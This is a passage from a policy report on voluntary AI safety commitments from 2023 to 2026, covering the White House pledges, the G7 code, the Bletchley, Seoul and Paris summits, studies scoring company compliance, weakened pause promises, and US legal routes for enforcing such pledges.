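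The White House also became less ambitious about what would follow. In July, it promised to work with allies on "a strong international framework" for AI and mentioned discussions at the United Nations. In September, it mentioned neither and said only that it "continues to engage" with allies and partners. This could be ordinary editing, but foreign officials hoping for a treaty would have had reason to notice the change.

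### From Luleå to Bletchley

The White House pledges were one of several overlapping efforts in 2023. In another, the G7 leaders set up a process on generative AI in Hiroshima on 20 May, under Japan's presidency.

Eleven days later, the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, met in Luleå, Sweden. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Margrethe Vestager, a European Commission vice-president, said they were working on a voluntary code of conduct. According to NY1 (2023), they meant it to apply until governments could pass laws, and Vestager expected a draft "within the next few weeks". Town and Country Today reported that officials would ask industry for feedback and then invite companies to sign.

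Other countries could join later. Blinken wanted the code to be open to "like-minded countries", and Vestager hoped to include Canada, the UK, Japan and India, according to The Times of Israel's *EU, US prepare common code of conduct on artificial intelligence*. All four were on the White House's list in July. OpenAI's Sam Altman also took part in the Luleå talks, so a company that would have to keep the promises could comment before most of those governments could. The European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology council* (2023) describes a panel on large AI models held alongside the ministers' meeting, which Blinken attended.

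Vestager named two ideas for the code, watermarking and external audits, according to Information Age's *EU/US global AI code of conduct ‘within weeks’*. The July pledges included watermarking and some testing by outside experts, but no audit of whether companies met their commitments. Vestager may not have influenced the watermarking pledge, since Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity adviser, had already urged companies to consider watermarking in April, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

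The transatlantic code never appeared as a separate document. The White House announced its own pledges instead, and the joint work continued in the G7, in which the EU also takes part. G7 ministers agreed on 7 September to prepare principles and a code for developers. They had a report from the OECD, which had asked each member what it saw as the main risks and opportunities of generative AI. In October, the European Commission briefly opened the draft principles to public comment. The leaders published the finished code on 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI.

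The American pledges clearly influenced the G7 code. In July, the companies promised to report their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use". The G7 code calls for the same reporting in the same words, except that it uses "domains" instead of "areas", as does the full text of the pledges. The phrase appears again in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The code also repeats the pledges' unusual pairing of cybersecurity with "insider threat safeguards". It is much less clear whether the G7's early discussions influenced the July pledges.

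On 27 October, just before its Bletchley summit, the British government published a list of nine practices for frontier developers. It also asked companies to publish their own safety policies, and the seven that had made the White House pledges in July did so. One of the nine practices was "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance how dangerous a model must become before the company adds safeguards or stops work. The July pledges contained nothing like this practice, which later became the core of the Seoul commitments.

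Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They included China and 18 of the 20 countries that the White House had consulted, all except Mexico and New Zealand. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but doesn't require companies to do anything specific. The next day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release.

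### Three ways to write a shared text

The 2023 White House pledges did not require companies to label AI-written text. If Japan had wanted that included, its chances would have depended heavily on how the White House consulted other governments.

Japan could have asked for changes to the White House pledges, but the American government and the companies controlled the wording and could have changed nothing. Because few people had to agree on each sentence, the process was fast and the drafters could be fairly specific. But the twenty governments consulted had no reason to defend a text they hadn't written or approved.

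In the G7, Japan could have refused to accept the code until it covered text, and the United States could have refused to accept one that did. Negotiators usually resolve such a deadlock by adding a qualification. The G7 code calls for watermarks only "where technically feasible", and it lets each jurisdiction carry out the eleven actions in its own way. Countries outside the G7 had less influence, since most could only support the code once it was finished. Japan set up a group for these countries in May 2024.

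Britain and South Korea needed companies' signatures for the Seoul commitments, not other governments' consent. To change the text, Japan would have had to persuade the two hosts, who would then have had to persuade Google, Mistral, Zhipu and the other companies. Any company whose signature the hosts badly wanted could have bargained by threatening not to sign. This probably helps explain why the text includes a firm promise not to deploy a model above a danger threshold but lets each company choose the threshold.

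| Method | Who can change the text | Time taken | Cost in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government drafts and sounds out others (White House, 2023) | The government and the companies | About 11 weeks from the chief executives' White House meeting to the announcement | Low; foreign governments have no veto |
| Several governments negotiate (G7, 2023) | Every member | Just over five months from Hiroshima to the code | High; members add qualifications until all of them agree |
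| Two hosts recruit companies (Seoul, 2024) | The hosts, and companies that they want to sign | Six and a half months between the Bletchley and Seoul summits | Mixed; clear duties, but companies choose the thresholds |

Another advantage of the Seoul method is that a company can sign something its own government won't. Chinese officials took part in the Seoul summit, but China did not sign the ministers' statement. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, did sign the company commitments. This method is probably the best of the three for getting promises from developers in rival countries.

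The G7 method is better for getting governments to write similar laws later, because each government has already accepted the text. Even so, its members have regulated AI very differently. The EU imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, while Japan's AI law has no fines.

### What consultation is for

The most practical reason to consult is to keep the rules compatible, so that developers can write one report on a new model instead of several slightly different ones. The White House said in July 2023 that it wanted its commitments to "support and complement" the G7 process, Britain's summit and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum that India chaired. The shared wording in the later texts suggests that this worked, though the reason may be that the United States published first and then helped write the G7 code, rather than that it consulted the twenty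 governments before July.

Consultation can also bring in more companies. Two of the eight that joined in September were Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability, which is British, and both governments were on the White House's list of those it had consulted. There is no evidence that either government encouraged its local company to sign, though it would have been natural to do so. The companies also had a good commercial reason to appear beside much larger American rivals.

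Avoiding surprise requires much less work. A minister in Canberra who hears about the pledges a day early can prepare an answer for journalists, and a regulator can check whether the pledges conflict with local law. Neither needs power over the text. Avoiding surprise is probably most of what the 2023 consultation achieved, because the White House moved quickly and little visibly changed.

A list of consulted countries also makes a national announcement look more international. The fact sheets do not claim that any of the twenty endorsed the commitments, but a hurried reader could easily get that impression. A government that had raised serious objections would still appear on the list. The administration could have made this clear by publishing a sentence or two on what each government thought.

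### The Paris refusal

Even a full negotiation doesn't guarantee agreement. In February 2025, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley, with India as co-chair. About 60 countries, including China, supported the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The two governments therefore had different reasons for not signing. Stronger wording on security and governance might have satisfied Britain, but a more detailed plan for governing AI would probably have made the text less acceptable to the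 United States.

The refusal mattered because most frontier developers are American. A statement without American support could still guide other governments, but it gave the United States no new reason to regulate those developers. The refusal also showed how quickly a government can abandon a process it helped to build. Britain had started the summits, and the United States had supported the Bletchley Declaration 15 months earlier, under a different president.

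The companies had promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and that deadline applied whether or not the US government signed the summit's statement. Company promises are weaker than law, but these were less exposed to a change of president.

### The accord of September 2026

A company, rather than a government, seems to have started the 2026 accord. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) says Mark Zuckerberg reportedly pitched it at a White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Asia Times dated Xi's visit to 24 September. If the dinner took place that day, Zuckerberg and the other signatories went from the idea to the signing in five days, which is too little time to seriously consult twenty governments.

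The published accounts of the signing focus heavily on domestic concerns. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the White House meeting was aimed at Americans' fears about AI. In Duball's report, Dario Amodei spoke of winning the AI race "safely", and Jensen Huang spoke of AI's importance to the nation's prosperity. Neither report mentions a foreign government's comments on the text. The December meeting that set the deadlines also seems to have been purely American. Stan lists five US officials who took part, including Jay Clayton and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, but nobody from abroad.

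China is the only country that might have heard something in advance. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi talked in May about "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which guardrails, Trump said the standard ones. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to resume official talks on AI governance, and Asia Times expected the dangers of frontier models to be near the top of the September agenda.

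None of this amounts to consulting China about the accord. After announcing it, Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at the summit (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A week before the signing, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). Given that view, his administration had little reason to ask other governments to comment.

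The lack of consultation does less harm here than it might have done in 2023, because the accord mostly concerns how companies organise themselves. A Dutch regulator, for example, has no strong interest in which directors sit on Meta's board committee. Consultation matters more for the external audits, because EU rules on safety and security apply to the same companies' most capable models. Talks with the European Commission could have helped to design one outside assessment that served both the US and the EU. Without them, a company may end up paying two teams to examine much the same controls.

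### How other governments responded

A week earlier, on 22 September, the Dutch government published a statement from leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They wanted mandatory testing before a model's release, with assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

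The accord meets only part of this. It has external assessors, but it doesn't require a test before release or specify how much access the assessors should get. It also gives no role to other governments. Singapore's prime minister signed the statement, but an American developer's report of a serious incident could go to the task force in Washington and never reach Singapore, even if people there used the same model.

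The statement also shows that the countries consulted in 2023 had since diverged. Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore supported it, but Britain, China, France, India, Japan and the United States did not. Without the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, the 21 supporters could set conditions for selling models in their own markets but would struggle to inspect unreleased models.

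In early September, before the accord, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, argued that the United States was arriving at the same protections through courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). The day after the signing, Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted a pledge without legal force with EU fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. That comparison was a journalist's, and the Commission doesn't seem to have responded formally to the accord.

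Britain has been more active, but it too has avoided answering the accord directly. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prime minister offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham promised global standards in his UN speech, hours after Trump rejected them, but he also used the speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States, so openly criticising the accord a week later would have been awkward.

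Burnham set out his plan in more detail on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact" and gives it four aims:

- People can keep AI under control, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
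- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The plan combines the earlier methods. The British government has chosen the aims, and its AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards "for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Other governments can then criticise specific proposals before they are final, a chance the White House did not visibly offer in 2023. Burnham also spoke to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the announcement, and planned to speak to Sam Altman. As at Luleå, some of the companies had a chance to comment before most governments.

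The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States, China or any other member could block or weaken the compact. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a summary of a Politico analysis, Britain must deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within its own government. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to win support for stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. But that crisis had already hurt most members, and no AI incident has yet done comparable damage.

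Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare British companies from rules that soon need changing. The risk is that any G20 member could delay British legislation by delaying the compact. Britain could reduce that risk by setting a deadline after which it would go ahead with its own bill, which might also make the other members negotiate faster.

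## Have developers kept their promises?

Developers have partly kept their promises, as far as outsiders can tell. The leading developers have published evidence that they did most of what they promised the White House in 2023, while some other signatories have published very little. At least 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have released the safety framework they promised. But several of the largest have since weakened their strictest Seoul commitment, which was to stop work on a model that is too dangerous.

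### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments. It scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the eight commitments. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits which staff can access the weights.

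The researchers counted only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest until it agreed on a score. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For instance, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, but nobody had defined what that meant.

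| Score | Signed in July 2023 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | |
| 80.0% | Google | |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta | |
| 53.3% | | IBM |
| 50.0% | | Nvidia |
| 46.7% | | Salesforce |
| 43.3% | | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Inflection | Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | | Apple |

The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met 25 of the 30 indicators, while Apple met four. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had much less time than the others to meet them.

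A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, so a company with an excellent insider-threat programme that it never mentioned would get a zero. Scores could also be too high, because a company could earn a point for a published claim that nobody had checked. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

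The commitment on public reports is the exception because the companies promised to publish. Every company described what its main model could do, which also helps market the model. But OpenAI missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. These missed points are better evidence of a broken promise than any of the zeros for security, although the White House never specified how much detail a report needed.

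### Why the watermarking scores are so high

The companies did best on watermarking and provenance, with an average of 92.2%. Fourteen of them got full marks, but many did so automatically. The promise covers only AI-made sound and pictures, and Wang and colleagues gave the points to companies that don't develop models for either. The seven companies that do averaged 83.9%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment, largely because many of them follow an existing industry standard for recording where a file came from.

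Watermarking accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so awarding those points to companies that make no audio or image models noticeably raises their scores. Suppose such a company received credit for 11 indicators, including all four for watermarking. It would score 37%. Without those four indicators, it would have met seven of 26, or 27%. Leaving out promises that didn't apply to a company would have been fairer, but it would have made the totals harder to compare.

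The promise to protect model weights had the lowest average score of the eight, at 16.7%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. However, some signatories largely don't develop models, so they could hardly be expected to describe how they protect the weights.

The average rises to 22.9% if Palantir gets all three points for weight security, as it does in one table in the full version of the paper. The lower figure follows the paper's text, where Palantir is among the 11 companies with no points and no company gets full marks. Either way, most companies had published nothing that would let an outsider judge whether a thief could copy their models.

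### Sharing information and rewarding reports

All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum to share information, because they all belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Developers have since made some progress. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. In February 2026, the Forum said that members had successfully done so, but did not say which companies had shared what, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written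 requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

The average score for rewarding outsiders who report faults was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. These low scores are surprising because a bounty programme works only if people know about it, so a company has little reason to keep one secret. Salesforce said that its bug bounty programme met the commitment, but Wang and colleagues gave the company no point because it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems. They also rejected Meta's claim that it had shared information by publishing descriptions of its models, because the commitment was to share more than a company would publish anyway.

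### Which Seoul signatories have published a framework

The promise to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check, because it only requires seeing whether the framework exists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists 12 companies that had one in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All 12 had signed at Seoul or joined later.

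The other eight signatories had not published a frontier AI safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published such a framework. Three of the signatories from Europe, the Gulf and South Korea had not published one either.

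Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had not published a framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which can require a developer to give a framework to the EU AI Office. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public can't see, but it promised in Seoul to publish one.

Some of the published frameworks also leave out things the companies promised. METR's comparison shows that nine of the 12 set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three. So by the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the Seoul signatories had a public framework that clearly covered both when a model becomes too dangerous and what the company would then stop doing.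 A company could define its thresholds by something other than capability, but it would be hard to keep the promise "not to develop or deploy" a model without any rule for stopping.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the same 12 frameworks in more detail for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

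The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore do much better by adopting practices that other companies already use.

The gap was largest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that combined the best practices would score 75%. Most companies scored zero on having an executive whose job is to oversee risk, while Anthropic scored 75% because it describes such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Adding an auditor doesn't require a breakthrough in AI research, so these scores are hard to excuse on technical grounds.

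Every company scored below 25% for defining an acceptable level of risk, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. These low scores are more understandable, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate, for instance, the chance that a model helps to cause a pandemic. Cohere's framework also concentrates on harms such as malware and discrimination rather than catastrophes, so a study of catastrophic risk was likely to rate it poorly.

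All these figures measure what companies have promised, not what they have done. A company that promised to test every model for three months and then released the next one after three days would keep the same score, and a careful company with a badly written framework would score poorly. The wording still matters, because outsiders can't show that a company has broken a promise if it only said it "may consider" doing something. Most of the frameworks use this kind of language for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

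Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Since the Seoul commitments require companies to explain such changes, an unexplained change may break them even if the new framework is reasonable.

### The record in 2026

The Future of Life Institute tries to measure conduct as well as promises. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

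The index shows that developers can have a framework without fully applying it. Two years after the Seoul summit, the institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, but those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Its reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. xAI has formally kept its promise to publish a framework, but the framework may have little influence on what the company releases.

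OpenAI did well on outside testing overall, but disclosed that some of this testing finished only after many of its own staff had started using the model. A model can do damage even before its release. The institute also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

The most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. In December 2025, they were four of the six companies whose frameworks had both thresholds and rules for stopping. The reviewers accused the four of changing their own standards to make them easier to meet. Part of the problem is that a company can now cite a less careful competitor as a reason not to stop, and its competitor can do the same.

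OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are a reasonable answer to the charge that it could quietly abandon its rules, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

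The grades warrant some caution. The institute relies mainly on public information and generally has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. A panel with different views might have given higher grades, but Mistral would still have lacked a framework.

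Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers that publish their model weights. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. This is a serious argument about how to make AI safe, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't publish the framework it had promised, especially since Meta published one while it was still releasing its weights.

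### Early access for British testers

It can be hard to say whether a company has broken a promise, as the British government's dispute with developers shows. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, several companies agreed around the time of the November 2023 Bletchley summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

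In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the institute some early access, but that other leading developers had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before release was a good idea but very difficult to put into practice. His concern was reasonable, because a developer often changes a model until shortly before its release, and several governments might want to test it at once. But the companies could have foreseen those difficulties when they agreed to the testing.

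The companies had never signed a document specifying which models they would share, how early, or with what access. A developer could therefore say that it supported testing and was still working out how to do it. Critics could just as reasonably say that the agreement was meant to prevent models from being released without early testing.

Access later improved. British and American government testers examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December. So at least two developers did what the British government had announced, about a year after the announcement. Those tests don't show that developers give early access to every important model, and only the testers and the companies know how many models were released without it.

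### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a report on its safety tests. Under the 2023 White House commitments, Google had promised to publish one for each significant new release. It had also promised at the Seoul summit to be open about how it was carrying out its safety commitments.

Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said in early April that the release was experimental. She said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a report when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities and tests) on 16 April and added more detail later that month.

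In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Google's defence holds up better against the wording of its promises than against their purpose. Neither promise set a deadline for the report, so publishing it three weeks late didn't clearly break either one. But the report is supposed to help people judge a model they are about to use, and the public was already using this one. Calling a release experimental doesn't make the model any safer. If that label justified a delay, a company could delay almost every report it had promised. A future pledge could avoid this dispute by requiring the report on the first day anyone outside the company can use the model.

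### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Many people saw this as the most important promise any AI company had made, because it committed Anthropic to stop even if nobody else did.

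Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to halt if a model reached a threshold, unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy allows more flexible responses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic would previously have paused alone but now would only consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors.

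Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as an improvement that kept what had worked and made its decisions more open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports on its models and outside reviews of those reports. One executive gave a blunter reason for the change, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

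*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself permanently.

Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so it followed the Seoul rule on revising a framework. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds, because that promise has no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic would clearly break the promise only if it developed or deployed such a model, and there is no public evidence that it has. But the new policy makes it much easier for Anthropic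 to do so without breaking its own rules.

The executive is describing the free-rider problem, which weakens any voluntary scheme. This is a good reason not to make such a promise but a weaker reason to withdraw one, since Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and won a good deal of trust by promising to stop regardless of what they did.

The policy has kept changing quickly. Anthropic lists three further versions by the end of May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* shows a fourth, version 3.4. Frequent revisions can mean that a company is learning, but an outsider now has to compare five texts from one year to know what Anthropic currently promises.

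### Did the pledges change anything?

A company that keeps a promise might have done the same thing without it, and the White House scores can't rule this out. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged roughly 70%, compared with 42.5% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. The first group had two more months to act, but the second had at least 15 months, so the extra time can't explain much of the gap.

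The individual scores support their suspicion. Six of the first seven signatories made up the Frontier Model Forum, and all six scored at least 66%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group. One company's score isn't conclusive, but it suggests that being a large developer of frontier models mattered more than signing early. Such companies have more safety staff and publish more about their models.

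Some of the evidence for compliance may also be older than the pledge. Wang and colleagues looked for company actions from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first commitments. OpenAI, for example, got both points for rewarding people who report faults, but it had announced its bug bounty programme in April 2023. By contrast, four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum within a week of promising to set up or join such a forum, so the pledge is more likely to have brought it about, or at least sped it up.

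Researchers could do better by also scoring the same companies' behaviour in June 2023 on the same 30 indicators. The increase by the end of 2024 would show how much their behaviour had changed, but not why, because the whole industry was growing and attracting more scrutiny. To isolate the effect of the commitments, researchers would also have to score similar companies that hadn't signed.

Suppose the signatories went from meeting 10 indicators to 20 on average, while comparable companies that made no promise went from 10 to 17. The pledge would then probably explain about three of the signatories' ten additional indicators. This comparison could still be misleading if companies signed because they were already planning to improve. Researchers also lack data like the emissions reports that King and Lenox used to test the chemical industry's promise.

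The Seoul commitments provide better evidence because they had a deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the pledge can't have caused those. But six companies in three countries (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just as the pledge came due, although xAI's was only a draft. They are very unlikely to have chosen the same two weeks independently. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign, still had no framework in June 2026.

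The pledge therefore very probably caused some companies to publish a framework, or at least to publish it sooner. It may not have changed how those companies handled dangerous models, because a framework written quickly to meet a deadline could just describe what the company already did.

The most convincing evidence would come from decisions that went against a company's commercial interests, such as delaying a release or abandoning a model. Every signatory of the White House commitments reported what its model could do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway, and none got the point for helping citizens to understand AI. The best public example so far is from August 2026, when OpenAI paused some training after a model appeared to reach the company's highest danger threshold. But OpenAI had just been involved in a serious security breach, and might have paused without any framework.

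Companies' internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. If minutes show that staff wanted to release a model but executives delayed it because the framework required another test, then the framework affected the decision. It probably had no effect if the minutes never mention it. An outside auditor could look for such cases and report how often a commitment had changed a decision, without publishing commercial secrets.

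The effect of later pledges will be harder to measure. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and several American states have since passed laws that require frameworks. A company that improves its framework now may be keeping a promise or obeying a law. The period between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and August 2025 is therefore probably the best one for studying what a pledge can do by itself. Researchers would need to collect records from that period before companies delete old web pages and staff move on.

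## Who can enforce a voluntary promise?

The White House texts of 2023 and 2026 specify no penalty for breaking the promises and no one to enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but safety advocates said that this was not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). No court can fine a signatory for breaking the accord if it hires no auditor by 31 December.

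Other laws can still apply when a company breaks a voluntary promise. Most of them punish the company for misleading someone or causing harm, so the promise matters mainly as evidence.

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Remedy | Use on an AI safety pledge by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | Federal Trade Commission | A misleading statement that matters to reasonable consumers | Order to stop; large penalties mainly for breaking the order | No known case |
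| State consumer law | State attorneys general, and private parties in some states | Much the same, with differences between states | Injunction, penalties per violation, sometimes damages | Suits against OpenAI cite one; no ruling yet |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, often with intent or recklessness | Compensation for losses, penalties | No known case |
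| Contract and purchasing | The other party to the contract | A binding term and a breach | Damages, cancellation, exclusion from future contracts | No known case |
| Tort and computer-access law | People and companies that suffered harm | Carelessness or unauthorised access that caused the harm | Compensation, injunction | A suit over the Hugging Face breach, but not over a pledge as such |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Grounds under export law; no broken promise needed | Limits on who may use a model | Used on two Anthropic models for security reasons |

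### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, deception has three elements:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

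The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer repeats one of the 2023 promises on its product page, saying that outside experts red-team every major model before release. It then releases a major model that only its own staff have tested. The statement is false, and investigators could prove it from the company's contracts, invoices and access records. A hospital choosing a model would reasonably take the statement literally. The statement is probably also material, because the hospital might otherwise have bought a rival model that outsiders had tested.

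Now suppose the page says the company "empowers" its safety teams, another word from the 2023 commitments. The company could defend the claim by citing the teams' budget and their weekly meeting with the chief executive. Executives could have overruled the teams on a release, but a reasonable customer wouldn't expect safety staff to win every argument. Courts often dismiss such wording as puffery, vague praise that no sensible buyer relies on.

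A promise about the future is also harder to disprove than a statement about current practice. A company that says "We will have external red-teaming" and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC would need evidence that the company never planned to do the testing, or that it kept advertising the promise after dropping it. Anthropic has a web page, last updated in July 2026, on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. A claim to be working towards a commitment is rarely plainly false, so it is harder to disprove than a claim to be meeting one.

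The FTC has for more than two decades enforced privacy policies in this way, and companies write those promises for themselves too. In 2012, it settled with Facebook over broken privacy promises but imposed no fine. Facebook then violated the resulting order and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. The FTC might treat a developer that broke a safety pledge similarly, first issuing an order that made the pledge a legal duty and imposing heavy penalties only if the developer broke it again.

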